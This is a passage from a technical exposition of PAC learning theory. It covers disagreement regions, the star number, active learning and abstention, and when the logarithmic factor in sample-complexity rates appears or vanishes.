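Finite VC dimension matters here only because it makes r_n tend to 0, so the result extends to any class whose version space converges to the target. The surviving hypotheses come to agree at almost every point exactly when r_n tends to 0 and the core has probability 0.

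The core is often large when the target is simpler than the class allows. *Activized Learning* considers unions of at most two intervals under the uniform distribution. A target with two separate intervals has a core of four points. If the target is a single interval, a hypothesis can include a tiny second interval anywhere, so the core is the whole domain. Targets with large cores need not be rare. In some countable classes of VC dimension 2, under suitable distributions, every concept has a core of positive probability.

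The core always has probability 0 on a countable instance space. A point of probability p > 0 can't belong to it, since any hypothesis with error below p labels that point correctly. The core also has probability 0 for any countable class of VC dimension 1. Countability is needed here, because the class of the empty set and all single-point sets also has VC dimension 1, and under the uniform distribution the core of its empty set is the whole instance space.

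The distribution also matters. Suppose the hypotheses are half-planes and the target labels every point 0. If P is uniform on a circle, a line can cut off a short arc around any point, so the core is the whole circle. If P is uniform on a disc, half-planes of small probability reach only points near the edge, so the core is the edge, which has probability 0. However, the region these half-planes cover shrinks slowly as the error falls, and those with error at most 0.001 together still cover about 2.8% of the disc.

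### Three measures of disagreement

To turn a bound on r_n into a bound on the region, one needs to know how much larger DIS(B(c, r)) is than r. The disagreement coefficient θ(r₀) is the largest value of

P(DIS(B(c, r)))/r

over all r > r₀, or 1 if that is larger. (It has nothing to do with the threshold θ.) Hanneke introduced it in 2007 to analyse active learning. If r_n ≤ r for some r > r₀, the region has probability at most θ(r₀)·r. The core has probability 0 exactly when θ(r₀) grows more slowly than 1/r₀ as r₀ tends to 0.

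Jamieson (2010), in *Realizable Active Learning Notes*, lists a disagreement coefficient of 2 for thresholds and infinity for intervals, where the infinite value is for the worst target. Under the uniform distribution on [0, 1], a target interval that has length w and lies away from the ends has a coefficient equal to the larger of 4 and 1/w, so a target of length 0.01 has coefficient 100. For half-spaces whose boundary passes through the centre of a sphere in k dimensions, with P uniform on the sphere, the coefficient is within a factor of 4 of π√k at small radii.

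*A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2015) defines a different measure, the version space compression size, as the smallest number of sample points whose labels alone leave the same version space V_n as the whole sample.

- For thresholds it is 2, the two neighbours of the target, once there are examples on both sides.
- For an interval target it is 4 once there are at least two positive examples and a negative one on each side. The four points are the outermost positives and the nearest negatives.
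- For the empty target it is n. Leaving out x_i would let back in a short interval around x_i, so every example is needed.
- For rectangles in k dimensions, Wiener and colleagues assume that the coordinates are independent and continuous and that every rectangle in the class has probability at least λ. The size is then at most (8k/λ) ln(8k/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. In the plane, with λ = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, that is 369 points, however large the sample.
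- For half-spaces in k dimensions, when the data come from a mixture of normal distributions with independent coordinates, it is at most a constant times (ln n)^(k−1) with probability 95%.

The bound for rectangles comes from looking at one side at a time. At most 2k positive examples fix the smallest consistent rectangle. Moving outwards from one side, negative examples matter only up to the first one directly facing it, since no consistent rectangle can extend past that example. Because the rectangle is not too small, such an example turns up quickly.

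Wiener and colleagues prove that the compression size and the disagreement coefficient bound each other, up to factors of the VC dimension and some logarithms.

Both depend on the target and the distribution, whereas the star number s depends only on the class H. It is the largest number of points for which H contains a hypothesis h such that, for each point, another hypothesis in H differs from h at that point and agrees with h at the others. For thresholds it is 2, because only the nearest point on each side of the threshold can have its label changed alone. For intervals it is infinite, because the empty set labels every point 0 and a short interval can change the label of any one of them. It is also infinite for rectangles, for the same reason, and for half-planes, because a line can cut off any one of a set of points on a circle.

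The star number s is the largest compression size over all targets and samples. Suppose a smallest determining set has m points. Dropping any one of them readmits a hypothesis that differs from the target at that point but at none of the other m − 1. So the m points satisfy the definition of the star number, and m ≤ s. Conversely, if a sample consists only of such points, its determining set must include all of them. The largest disagreement coefficient over all targets and distributions is also s.

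Hanneke (2024), in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*, proves that no infinite class has both a finite star number and a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that predicts labels one at a time. For example, thresholds on [0, 1] have star number 2 but infinite Littlestone dimension. The class containing the empty set and all single-point sets has Littlestone dimension 1 but an infinite star number.

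### A bound for every distribution

If the star number is finite, the region of disagreement shrinks at a rate of 1/n for every distribution and target. With probability at least 1 − δ,

P(DIS(V_n)) ≤ C (s + ln(1/δ))/n,

where C is a universal constant. There is no factor of ln n, unlike in the general bound on r_n.

The proof relies on the region of disagreement never growing. In the 2015 article on error bounds, Hanneke considers any rule that maps each sample to a region that contains none of the sample points and never gains points as the sample grows. If the regions that the rule can produce form a family of VC dimension v, the region after n examples has mean probability at most 68(v + 1)/n. The region of disagreement contains no sample points because the surviving hypotheses all agree on the sample, and it never gains points because new examples only remove hypotheses.

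For a fixed target c in H, the regions of disagreement that samples can produce have VC dimension at most s. If these regions shatter a set of points, then for each point x in the set, some region contains x and no other point of the set. Some surviving hypothesis therefore differs from c at x and agrees with it at all the others. This is the flipping condition, so the set has at most s points. Hanneke's 2024 article shows the converse, so the star number of a class equals the largest VC dimension of these regions over all targets.

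To see how the logarithm disappears, let p be the probability of the region after n/2 examples. About pn/2 of the next n/2 examples land in it, and these behave like independent draws from P restricted to the region. The final region lies inside the old one and contains none of these draws. The standard guarantee for VC classes then limits its share of the old region to the order of

(s ln(pn/s) + ln(1/δ))/(pn).

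Multiplying by p gives the probability of the final region and leaves p only inside the logarithm. If p is of order (s + ln(1/δ))/n, then s ln(pn/s) is at most of order s + ln(1/δ). The bound at n/2 therefore implies the same bound at n, with the same constant if the constant is large enough. This step fails for the worst survivor's error region, because the worst survivor after n examples may be wrong in a different place from the worst survivor after n/2.

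The constants are generous. For thresholds, the theorem gives a mean of at most 204/n, about a hundred times the true value of 2/n.

If the star number is infinite, no rate holds for all distributions, for much the same reason as with infinite VC dimension. For every n, some hypothesis has 2n points that satisfy the flipping condition. Suppose that hypothesis is the target and P is uniform on those points. After n examples, at least half of the points are unseen, and for each unseen point some surviving hypothesis is wrong only there, so the region of disagreement has probability at least 1/2. Hanneke also uses the star number and the disagreement coefficient to sharpen the bounds on r_n itself.

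### Asking for labels only inside the region

In many applications, unlabelled examples are easy to collect, but labelling them takes much more work. Hanneke (2014), in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, gives the example of web pages. A program can collect millions of them, but a person has to read each one to decide whether it is news. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled.

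In 1994, David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner proposed going through the unlabelled examples in order and asking for a label only if the example lies in the current region of disagreement. Outside that region, all surviving hypotheses give the same label, which is correct because the target is one of them. For example, suppose a line separates the positive points from the negative points in the plane. If every line that fits the labels so far puts a new point on the negative side, the point must be negative.

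A learner that skips such labels has the same version space V_n after n examples as one that sees all n labels. Each label it requests removes at least one hypothesis, so the number of requests equals the number of times the version space changes. For thresholds, it requests only about 27 labels in a million examples. For intervals, it requests all million if the target is empty and about 140 if the target has length 0.01, 100 of them to find the first positive example.

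Wiener and colleagues show that the compression size bounds this count in general. The requested examples determine V_n, so their number is at least the compression size. With high probability, it is also at most the largest compression size along the way, times logarithmic factors.

If the disagreement coefficient θ stays bounded as r₀ tends to 0, the worst surviving error falls exponentially in the number of labels requested. Jamieson's proof works in rounds. If the worst surviving error is r, the disagreement region has probability at most θr. The learner requests enough labels inside the region to ensure that every survivor is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(2θ) of it. Survivors make no mistakes outside the region, so their error is now at most θr/(2θ) = r/2. Each halving takes on the order of θ(d ln θ + ln(n/δ)) labels, where n is the number of labels so far. A learner that receives labels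 for random examples typically has to double its sample to halve its error.

Wiener and colleagues consider classes of finite VC dimension on which ordinary consistent learning needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels to reach error ε. They prove that four properties are equivalent for these classes: the rule reaches error ε with a number of labels polynomial in ln(1/ε); the probability of the region of disagreement falls like 1/n, up to powers of ln n; the compression size grows no faster than a power of ln n; and the disagreement coefficient grows no faster than a power of ln(1/r₀).

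*Activized Learning* examines when choosing which examples to label reduces the number of labels needed. It analyses a method that uses half its labels on random examples, requests the rest only inside the region of disagreement, and passes the enlarged sample to an ordinary learner. For VC classes, this method improves on every ordinary learner as ε tends to 0, except in trivially easy cases, if and only if the core has probability 0 for every target and distribution, which is not true of intervals.

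Other methods can succeed where this one fails. If the target is again the empty interval and x is a random point outside the sample, the surviving intervals that contain x all lie within one gap between sample points, so they all label every point outside that gap 0. Some of them have error close to 0. *Activized Learning* therefore accepts their common label as correct, which leaves only a gap of mean length about 2/n in which to ask for labels. Repeating this step with more points gives a method that works for every VC class. But the inferred labels are reliable only in the limit. If the target is a short interval that no example has hit yet, the method wrongly labels it 0. For the empty target, finding a good hypothesis and confirming that it is good takes essentially as many labels as ordinary learning.

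The same difficulty appears with decision trees, which classify an example by testing its features one at a time. In *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026) study trees of height at most d on a data set of n points. If the points form a regular grid and no path tests the same feature twice, the disagreement coefficient is at most of order (ln n)^d. If a path may test the same feature twice, the coefficient is at least of order n^(1/k), where k is the number of features. If the points all lie on a diagonal line, it is of order n even without repeated tests, because a tree can isolate any one point by testing that one feature is not too large and another is not too small. When the target labels everything 0, each point therefore has a tree that is wrong only there, and together these trees' errors cover the whole data set,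 just as the short intervals cover [0, 1].

### Abstaining inside the region

A classifier that may abstain can use the same region by abstaining inside it and giving the survivors' common label everywhere else. If the target is in H and the labels are correct, it never makes a mistake. Any classifier with that guarantee must abstain at least as often, because the sample is consistent with both labels at every point in the region. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied this kind of selective classification in 2010, and their work introduced the term "version space compression size".

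This classifier's abstention rate equals the probability of the disagreement region. With 100 examples of a threshold, it abstains on about 2% of new points. But a classifier that must never be wrong can abstain often even when every surviving hypothesis has a small error. With a million examples of the empty interval target, every survivor is wrong on at most about 14 new points in a million, yet the classifier abstains on every new point.

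The learner can bound its abstention rate from its own sample. Wiener and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the region has probability at most

(10m ln(en/m) + 4 ln(2/δ))/n,

where m is the compression size of the sample. The idea is that any m of the examples determine a region by themselves. If the region is large, the other n − m examples are unlikely to miss it, and there are not too many ways to choose m examples out of n. For an interval target with m = 4, 10,000 examples guarantee an abstention rate below 3.7% at δ = 0.05. The actual rate is about 0.04%. For the empty target m = n, and the bound says nothing.

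*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, from February 2026, considers a stream of T examples in which an adversary may replace some of the random examples with others of its choice. All labels are still correct, but the learner does not know which examples are random. Every wrong prediction counts against the learner, as does every abstention on a random example, but abstaining on an injected example does not.

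Correctly labeled injected examples can only shrink the version space. The classifier that abstains inside the region of disagreement therefore makes no mistakes, and it abstains on random examples no more often than it would without the adversary. If the star number s is finite, the bound above limits the expected number of these abstentions to the order of s ln T. For thresholds, it is about 2 ln T.

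Learning is harder when the star number is infinite, even if the VC dimension is 1. The 2026 article uses a class whose instances are the nodes of a tree, and each concept assigns label 1 to the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf. The adversary splits the stream into about √T blocks of √T examples. The examples in each block are random children of one node on the target path, and only one of those children continues the path. One block, chosen at random, contains the genuine random data, but it looks like the others. Abstaining on an example adds about 1/√T to the expected loss, since that is the chance that its block is the genuine one. Until the child on the path appears, predicting 0 also adds about 1/√T, the chance that the example is that child. In a constant fraction of blocks, the child never appears, so every learner's total expected loss is at least of order √T. By contrast,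 earlier work showed that a learner that knows the distribution can keep its loss to order d² ln T.

Some learners do better than one that abstains throughout the region. The article's learner predicts a label only if a mistake would reduce a measure of the remaining uncertainty by at least a fixed amount, which limits its number of mistakes. For half-planes, its loss is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

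When labels are noisy, the version space may be empty, so a learner needs a different reason to abstain. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Zhu (2023) lets an active learner abstain, at a controlled penalty, when it is uncertain of the label. The resulting method is computationally efficient, needs exponentially fewer labels, and does not assume that the noise is low.

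## Where does the logarithm in the worst-case rate come from, and when does it disappear?

At a fixed confidence level, the classical guarantee for a class of VC dimension d bounds the worst surviving error r_n by a constant times d ln(n/d)/n. No learner can beat order d/n on every distribution. To see why, take d points that H shatters, give d − 1 of them probability 1/n each, and put the rest of the probability on the last one. Choose the target's labels at random. Each of the d − 1 points is missing from the sample with probability about 1/e, and the learner then mislabels it half the time. The expected error is about (d − 1)/(2en), or 0.18(d − 1)/n.

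Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved a high-confidence version of the lower bound in 1989. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) states it this way: for any ε up to 1/8, a learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples to have error at most ε with probability 99%. Apart from constants, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of ln(n/d), which is 11.5 for d = 10 and a million examples.

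### Waiting for the last point

A class of VC dimension 1 is enough to produce the logarithm. Let H consist of the empty set and the k single-point subsets of a set of k points. Let the target be the empty set and let P be uniform on the k points. Every example has label 0, and {x} stays in the version space until x appears in the sample. So r_n is 1/k until the sample contains every point, and 0 after that.

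Waiting for the full set is the coupon collector's problem. When j points are still missing, the next draw finds one of them with probability j/k, so the wait lasts k/j draws on average. The whole collection takes

k(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) ≈ k ln k + 0.58k

draws. For k = 100 this is 519, and the last ten points account for 293 of them. After 519 draws there is still a 42% chance that some point is missing, and in that case n·r_n is 5.19. For thresholds, which also have VC dimension 1, n·r_n averages 1.5. The excess grows with k. For any large n, a choice of k slightly above n/ln n keeps r_n at order ln n / n with a probability bounded away from zero.

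Each of these distributions is supported on finitely many points, so r_n eventually reaches 0, and the logarithm appears only because k grows with n. A single distribution can also produce the logarithm. For intervals with an empty target under the uniform distribution, r_n is the length of the longest gap between sample points, which is of order ln n / n at every n.

For larger d, *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (Auer and Ortner, 2007) uses the class of all sets of at most d points. The target is again empty, there are k = d/ε equally likely points, and the learner returns a largest set that fits the sample. As long as at least d points are missing from the sample, that set contains d of them and has error d/k = ε. It takes about (d/ε) ln(1/ε) draws to get the number of missing points below d. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, there are 1,000 points, and the learner needs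 about 4,660 draws on average. A learner that returned the smallest consistent set would always output the empty set and have zero error.

Up to a constant, the classical guarantee for consistent learners is the best possible one that depends only on d and ε. Simon (2015) gives the coupon-collector form of the proof in *An Almost Optimal PAC Algorithm*.

### Splitting the sample in half

Some classes converge faster than the worst-case rate, and the proof that the region of disagreement shrinks at rate s/n, where s is the star number, suggests how to find them. That proof compares the region after n examples with the region after n/2. In the 2015 article on error bounds, Hanneke applies the same split to the concept with the highest error among those still consistent with the sample.

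Let p be the probability of the region of disagreement after the first n/2 examples. Every hypothesis that survives all n examples is correct outside that region. Inside it, the survivors must also fit the roughly pn/2 later examples that land there, so the VC guarantee again limits the share of the region that each of them gets wrong. Multiplying that share by p gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

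r_n ≤ C (d ln(pn/d) + ln(1/δ))/n,

where C is a universal constant and the logarithm counts as 1 if it is smaller than that.

The logarithm now depends on pn, the rough number of examples in the region, instead of n. If the region shrinks like 1/n, then pn stays bounded and the factor stops growing. With the bound on p from the star number, the result is

r_n ≤ C (d ln(min(s, n)/d) + ln(1/δ))/n.

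If s is infinite, the only general bound on p is 1, and the formula reduces to the classical one.

The disagreement coefficient θ can replace the star number, and the main term then becomes d ln θ(d/n)/n. Hanneke credits this bound to Evarist Giné and Vladimir Koltchinskii, who published it in 2006. Because θ depends on the target and the distribution, the bound can help when the star number is infinite. For example, a target interval of length 0.01 under the uniform distribution has coefficient 100. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6 at every sample size, while ln(n/2) reaches 20 at a billion examples.

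These theorems describe growth, but their constants make them poor guides to actual sample sizes. Hanneke also proves a version that uses the compression size, which is at most 2 for thresholds. At δ = 0.05, this version bounds r_n for thresholds by about 352/n, while the true value is 3.68/n. The classical bound is smaller until n passes 10^50, even though it contains ln n.

### Three uniform rates

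The coupon collector also shows that a finite star number is necessary for the rate 1/n. By definition, some hypothesis in H has s points at which other hypotheses can flip its label one at a time. Make it the target, give s − 1 of the points probability ε each, and put the remaining probability on the last. (If s is infinite, use about 1/ε points.) While any light point is missing from the sample, the hypothesis that differs from the target only there survives, with error ε. Collecting all the light points takes about (1/ε) ln s draws. Combined with the bounds that hold for every learner, this means that if H has at least three hypotheses, then for every n some distribution and target make r_n at least of order

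(d + ln min(s, n) + ln(1/δ))/n

with probability greater than δ. So there are only three possibilities for the best rate that holds for all distributions and targets at once, in any class with at least three hypotheses:

| Class | Uniform rate of r_n | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finite star number | 1/n | thresholds |
| Finite VC dimension, infinite star number | ln n / n | intervals, rectangles, half-planes |
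| Infinite VC dimension | no convergence to 0 | finite unions of intervals |

No class has a uniform rate of, say, ln ln n / n.

The bounds agree as functions of n but combine d and s differently. The upper bound contains d ln(s/d) and the lower bound d + ln s. For d = 10 and s = 1,000, these are about 46 and 17. Hanneke notes that each is the right order for some classes, as two simple ones show.

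- Let H contain all sets of at most 10 points out of 1,000. The worst survivor can be wrong on ten missing points at once, as in Auer and Ortner's example, and r_n reaches the upper bound.
- Let H label nine special points freely and label at most one of 1,000 other points 1. If the target labels everything 0, the worst survivor is wrong on whichever special points are missing, whose total probability averages at most 9/(en), and on one other missing point, which adds at most order ln(1,000)/n. The total is of the order of the lower bound.

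Both classes have VC dimension 10 and a star number of about 1,000, so these two numbers do not determine the rate. When Hanneke wrote, nobody knew a necessary and sufficient condition on H for every consistent learner to reach the optimal order (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

### Cases without the logarithm

Half-spaces in k dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin have VC dimension k and, from three dimensions on, an infinite star number. Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long proved in 2013 that every consistent learner still achieves a rate of order (k + ln(1/δ))/n on them if P is isotropic and log-concave. A distribution is isotropic if it has mean 0 and the same variance in every direction. It is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave, as for a normal distribution or a uniform distribution on a convex body.

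The disagreement coefficient almost gives this result. For normal data only the direction of a point matters, so the coefficient is about π√k, as on the sphere. The bound has no ln n but keeps a factor of ln k. That factor comes from points far from the target's boundary. These points are in the region of disagreement because some survivor mislabels them, but each survivor mislabels very few of them. A half-space at a small angle to the target makes nearly all its errors in a narrow band along the target's boundary, and the band's probability is only a constant times the angle, whatever the dimension.

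Hanneke therefore repeats the split with a smaller region, chosen so that each survivor's error outside it is at most a sixteenth of the current error bound. These errors are too small to spoil the estimate, and the logarithm now depends on the size of the smaller region. Balcan, Andrei Broder and Tong Zhang first explored using a smaller region in 2007, for active learning of half-spaces, and Chicheng Zhang and Kamalika Chaudhuri generalised the approach in 2014. Hanneke's bound recovers Balcan and Long's theorem. In the earlier example of single-point sets under the uniform distribution, the region of disagreement keeps probability 1, but the smaller region can be empty because every survivor has error 0.

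In some classes the structure of H removes the logarithm for every distribution. *Learning a Group Element from Its Action* (2026) studies hypotheses that are elements of a group. Each hypothesis labels a point with the point it moves it to, so there can be more than two labels. For these classes every consistent learner is optimal up to a constant. In one such class there are d pairs of points, and each hypothesis swaps the members of some pairs and leaves the others alone. One labeled point from a pair determines both its labels, so the worst consistent hypothesis is wrong on exactly the pairs that the sample has missed. A pair of probability q contributes q(1 − q)^n to the mean error, which is less than 1/(en), so the mean of r_n is below d/(en).

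### The smallest consistent set

Even if the worst survivor's error rate includes the logarithm, another survivor's may not. A class is intersection-closed if the intersection of any two of its concepts is also in the class. Rectangles, conjunctions like those in Aldo's example, and sets of at most d points all qualify. Such a class normally has a smallest concept that contains all the positive examples. The closure algorithm outputs this concept, which is then the only member of Mitchell's most specific boundary S.

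At most d of the positive examples determine this set, just as the outermost point on each side determines the smallest rectangle. Auer and Ortner prove this, and a bound on the mean error follows. Suppose the learner sees all but one of n + 1 examples, with the hidden one chosen at random. The learner's set is wrong on the hidden example only if that example is one of the at most d that determine the smallest set for all n + 1. This happens with probability at most d/(n + 1), which therefore bounds the mean error after n examples. For rectangles in the plane, the bound is 4/(n + 1).

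The argument fails for the worst surviving hypothesis because d examples need not determine it. In the singleton example, each of the k points rules out a hypothesis that no other point rules out.

A bound that holds with high confidence took longer to prove. Auer and Ortner proved one with d ln d in place of d, and the optimal bound for classes with an extra combinatorial property. They left open whether the optimal bound holds for all intersection-closed classes. Malte Darnstädt's *The Optimal PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (2014) showed that it does. Hanneke obtained the same result with a constant about 15 times smaller. The proof uses the fact that the smallest consistent set can only grow towards the target as examples arrive, so its error region never gains points. The halving argument that removed the logarithm from the region of disagreement therefore works here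 too, and the error is at most (21d + 16 ln(3/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Choosing the examples

In the singleton example, the logarithm comes entirely from repeated draws. Someone who could choose the examples would pick each of the 100 points once and need 100 labels instead of 519. Reducing r_n to ε requires an ε-net for the error regions, and random sampling often uses more points than necessary to find one.

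Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy (2017), in *When are epsilon-nets small?*, measure the waste using Alexander's capacity, which is essentially the disagreement coefficient θ. They sort the error regions by probability, so that those in one group differ in size by at most a factor of two. By the definition of θ, all the regions in a group lie inside a set that is at most about θ times as large as any of them. Each region therefore fills at least 1/(2θ) of that set, and the ordinary ε-net theorem finds order dθ ln θ points in the set that meet them all, however small ε is. There are about log₂(1/ε) groups, so the net has order

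dθ ln θ ln(1/ε)

points in total. If θ is bounded, this grows like ln(1/ε), while a random sample needs order 1/ε points. The catch is that the error regions depend on the target, so whoever picks the points must already know it.

That is a natural assumption for a teacher, or for someone who has a large labelled data set and wants to train on a small part of it. Hanneke, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for ERMs*, ask how well a consistent learner can do on the whole data set after training on the best n examples in it, when an adversary picks the class's consistent learner and the data. They find three regimes, with the same dividing lines as for random examples. (Their theorem also covers data that no hypothesis fits perfectly, with the error measured relative to the best hypothesis.)

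- If the star number is finite, the error is exactly 0 once n is large enough. For data that some hypothesis fits, s examples suffice, because some s of them leave the same version space as the whole data set.
- If the star number is infinite and the VC dimension is finite, the error lies between order 1/n and order ln n / n. The lower bound needs only n + 1 points whose labels can flip one at a time. Any choice of n examples omits one of the points, and a hypothesis that is wrong only there survives, with error 1/(n + 1).
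- If the VC dimension is infinite, the error can be arbitrarily close to 1 for every n.

With random examples, the rate in the middle regime is always ln n / n. If the examples are chosen optimally, some classes in this regime reach 1/n, but others still have the logarithm. For those classes, repeated examples can't fully explain the logarithm, because no small set of points contains a point from every large error region. It is not known which rates between 1/n and ln n / n are possible, and Hanneke and colleagues note that this question is essentially the same as classifying the possible sizes of ε-nets.

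A particular learner can do far better than the worst one. The maximum-margin learner picks the half-space whose boundary is as far as possible from the examples. In k dimensions, some k + 1 examples from the data set (three in the plane) are always enough for it to find a half-space that labels the whole set correctly. Half-planes have an infinite star number, so a badly chosen consistent learner given n examples can still have error at least 1/(n + 1) on some data sets. Hanneke and colleagues show that with k or fewer examples, the maximum-margin learner's error can be as high as 1/2, and so can the error of any learner whose half-space depends continuously on its examples.

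### Voting

For random examples and an arbitrary class, the logarithm can be unavoidable if the learner must output a member of H. Let H consist of the 101 single-point subsets of a set of 101 points, this time without the empty set. Let the target be one of them, chosen at random, and let P be uniform on the other 100 points. Every example has label 0, so the learner has to guess the target from the points it has not seen. Until it has seen all 100 points, its guess is wrong with probability at least 1/2, and a wrong guess has error 1/100. Seeing all 100 again takes 519 draws on average. A learner allowed to output the empty set can achieve error 0 without any data.

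Simon found a general way out of H. Divide the sample into three blocks, train a consistent learner on the first block, on the first two and on all three, and label each point by majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three hypotheses are wrong. Suppose the first hypothesis has error p and the next block contains m examples. About pm of them fall where the first hypothesis is wrong, and the second hypothesis must be right on all of these. The VC guarantee inside that region, multiplied by p, bounds the probability that both are wrong by order

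d ln(pm/d)/m.

Since p is at most of order d ln(m/d)/m, the logarithm becomes ln ln(m/d). With 2K − 1 hypotheses, it becomes a logarithm iterated K times, but the constant grows roughly like 4^K.

On Auer and Ortner's class, a majority vote of three hypotheses is enough to reach the optimal order. The first hypothesis is wrong on at most 2d points, because it and the target each label at most d points 1. There are at most 2^(2d) ways to label those points, so the bound for finite classes applies inside the error region and adds no logarithm.

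Hanneke removed the remaining logarithm for every class with a recursive scheme that takes a vote among many hypotheses trained on heavily overlapping parts of the sample. Its error is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n, which matches the lower bound for all learners. The logarithm is therefore a property of the version space rather than of the learning problem.

In *Majority-of-Three*, Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) returned to three voters, this time training each on a separate block of the sample. They proved that the vote's mean error is of order d/n, a rate no single consistent learner can guarantee for every class, and conjectured that the vote is also optimal with high confidence. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*.

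The mean is the easier part, and their argument shows why two independent hypotheses have no logarithm when one can. Let q(x) be the probability, over random blocks of m = n/3 examples, that the learner is wrong at x. Consider the set G of points where q(x) exceeds some level a, and let β be its probability. On average, the learner is wrong on more than a share a of G. But its block contains about βm examples from G, and the VC guarantee inside G allows it to be wrong on only a small share. Comparing the two gives

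β ≤ (160/(am))(d ln(e/a) + 1).

Two hypotheses from independent blocks are both wrong at x with probability q(x)². Averaged over x, this probability is the integral of 2aβ over a from 0 to 1. The factor a cancels the 1/a in the bound on β, so the integral is at most 320(2d + 1)/m. For a single hypothesis, the mean error is the integral of β alone, and the bound on β grows without limit as a approaches 0. Small values of a correspond to errors spread thinly over many points, as in the singleton example, where a different missing point may be wrong each time. Two independent hypotheses rarely share such errors, so the vote usually corrects them.

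Summing over the three pairs of voters bounds the mean error by 2,880(2d + 1)/n. For a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy apply the same reasoning to several test points at once and get 10⁷(d + ln(1/δ))/n, which is above 1, and so guarantees nothing, until n exceeds ten million.

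## How fast is convergence when the distribution stays fixed?

On a fixed distribution, the worst surviving error r_n can fall much faster than the uniform rates. A uniform bound must hold for the worst distribution at each sample size, and that distribution usually changes as n grows. In the coupon-collector example, the factor of ln n persisted only because the number of points k grew with n. After 2,000 examples, the mean of r_n is about 0.0023 for k = 400. For k = 100 it is less than a millionth of that, because every point has almost certainly appeared.

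Real data usually come from one source that stays the same while the sample grows. In experiments in the early 1990s, David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro observed learning curves that fell much faster than the VC bounds.

### Constants that depend on the distribution

Hanneke and Xu classify the rates that remain possible when the distribution is fixed. R is a universal rate for H if, for every distribution P and every realizable target, there are positive constants C and c such that

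E[r_n] ≤ C·R(cn) for all n.

The constants in a universal rate, unlike those in a uniform rate, may depend on the distribution and target. The constant c matters mainly for exponential rates, where the error may decay as e^(−cn) for any c > 0. A universal rate R is exact if, in addition, there are a distribution, a target and a c > 0 for which E[r_n] is above a positive multiple of R(cn) at infinitely many n.

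If a class has at least three hypotheses and its version spaces converge, it has one of four exact rates: e^(−n), 1/n, ln n / n, or arbitrarily slow. "Arbitrarily slow" means that for any function R(n) that tends to 0, there is a distribution and target for which E[r_n] is at least of order R(n) for infinitely many n.

Finite classes converge at the exponential rate. The upper bound comes from the union bound over the wrong hypotheses, used earlier for the die. The lower bound uses the fact that among any three hypotheses, two agree at some point x and differ at another point x′. If each point has probability 1/2 and one of these two hypotheses is the target, then all n examples land on x with probability 2^(−n). When they do, the other hypothesis survives with error 1/2, so E[r_n] is at least 2^(−(n+1)).

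### Eluder sequences

For infinite classes, the rate depends on how the version space shrinks along infinite sequences of points. An infinite eluder sequence centred at a target c is a sequence x_1, x_2, … such that, for every k, some hypothesis agrees with c on x_1, …, x_{k−1} but disagrees with c at x_k. Each new point therefore removes at least one hypothesis from the version space, so a finite class has no infinite eluder sequence.

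Thresholds on the natural numbers have an infinite eluder sequence, 1, 2, 3, …, centred at the all-zeros concept. If the target labels every number 0, then for every k, after the numbers 1, …, k − 1 have appeared with label 0, the threshold at k is still in the version space, and it is wrong at k.

Every infinite class has an infinite eluder sequence. To construct one, we choose a point where two hypotheses disagree and split the class by the label each hypothesis gives that point. At least one part is infinite, so we keep an infinite part and repeat the step on it. Each step discards a hypothesis that agrees with all the earlier labels but not with the label of the part we keep.

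This makes 1/n a lower bound for every infinite class. Let x_i have probability 2^(−i), and for a given n ≥ 2 choose k so that 2^(k−1) lies between n and 2n. The points from x_k onwards have total probability 2^(−(k−1)) ≤ 1/n, so the sample misses all of them with probability at least 1/4. When it does, a hypothesis that is wrong at x_k stays in the version space, and its error is at least 2^(−k) ≥ 1/(4n). Hence E[r_n] ≥ 1/(16n), and the distribution does not depend on n. For thresholds on the natural numbers, the exact mean under this distribution is about 0.72/n.

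If a particular target has no infinite eluder sequence, convergence to it is exponential on every distribution, even if the class is infinite. The proof looks at the examples that some surviving hypothesis would have mislabelled on arrival. In any run, these examples form an eluder sequence, so there are finitely many of them. If the set of points that some survivor mislabels always kept a positive probability above some level, examples would land in it infinitely often. With probability 1, then, the probability of this set reaches 0 after finitely many examples. Choose k so that k examples are enough with probability at least 1/2, and cut a sample of size n into ⌊n/k⌋ batches of at least k examples. The version space of any single batch contains V_n, so r_n can be positive only if every batch fails:

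Pr(r_n > 0) ≤ 2^(−⌊n/k⌋).

For thresholds on the natural numbers, the convergence rate depends on the target. If the target is a threshold at t, only finitely many numbers lie below t, and any example with label 1 leaves only finitely many thresholds consistent with the data. No infinite eluder sequence exists, so convergence is exponential. Only the all-zeros target, which lies outside the class, slows the rate to 1/n.

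### Star-eluder sequences

The factor of ln n requires a star-eluder sequence, which is a stronger condition than an eluder sequence. As in the definition of the star number, a set of points is a star set centred at c if, for each point in the set, some hypothesis disagrees with c at that point and agrees with c on the rest of the set. A star-eluder sequence consists of consecutive blocks of 1, 2, 3, … points. Each block must be a star set centred at c, using only hypotheses from the version space that remains after c has labelled all the earlier blocks.

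The class of single-point subsets of the natural numbers, with the empty set as target, has an infinite star-eluder sequence. The blocks {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on form such a sequence because, after any number of blocks with label 0, each single-point subset of the next block is still in the version space and is wrong at only that one point.

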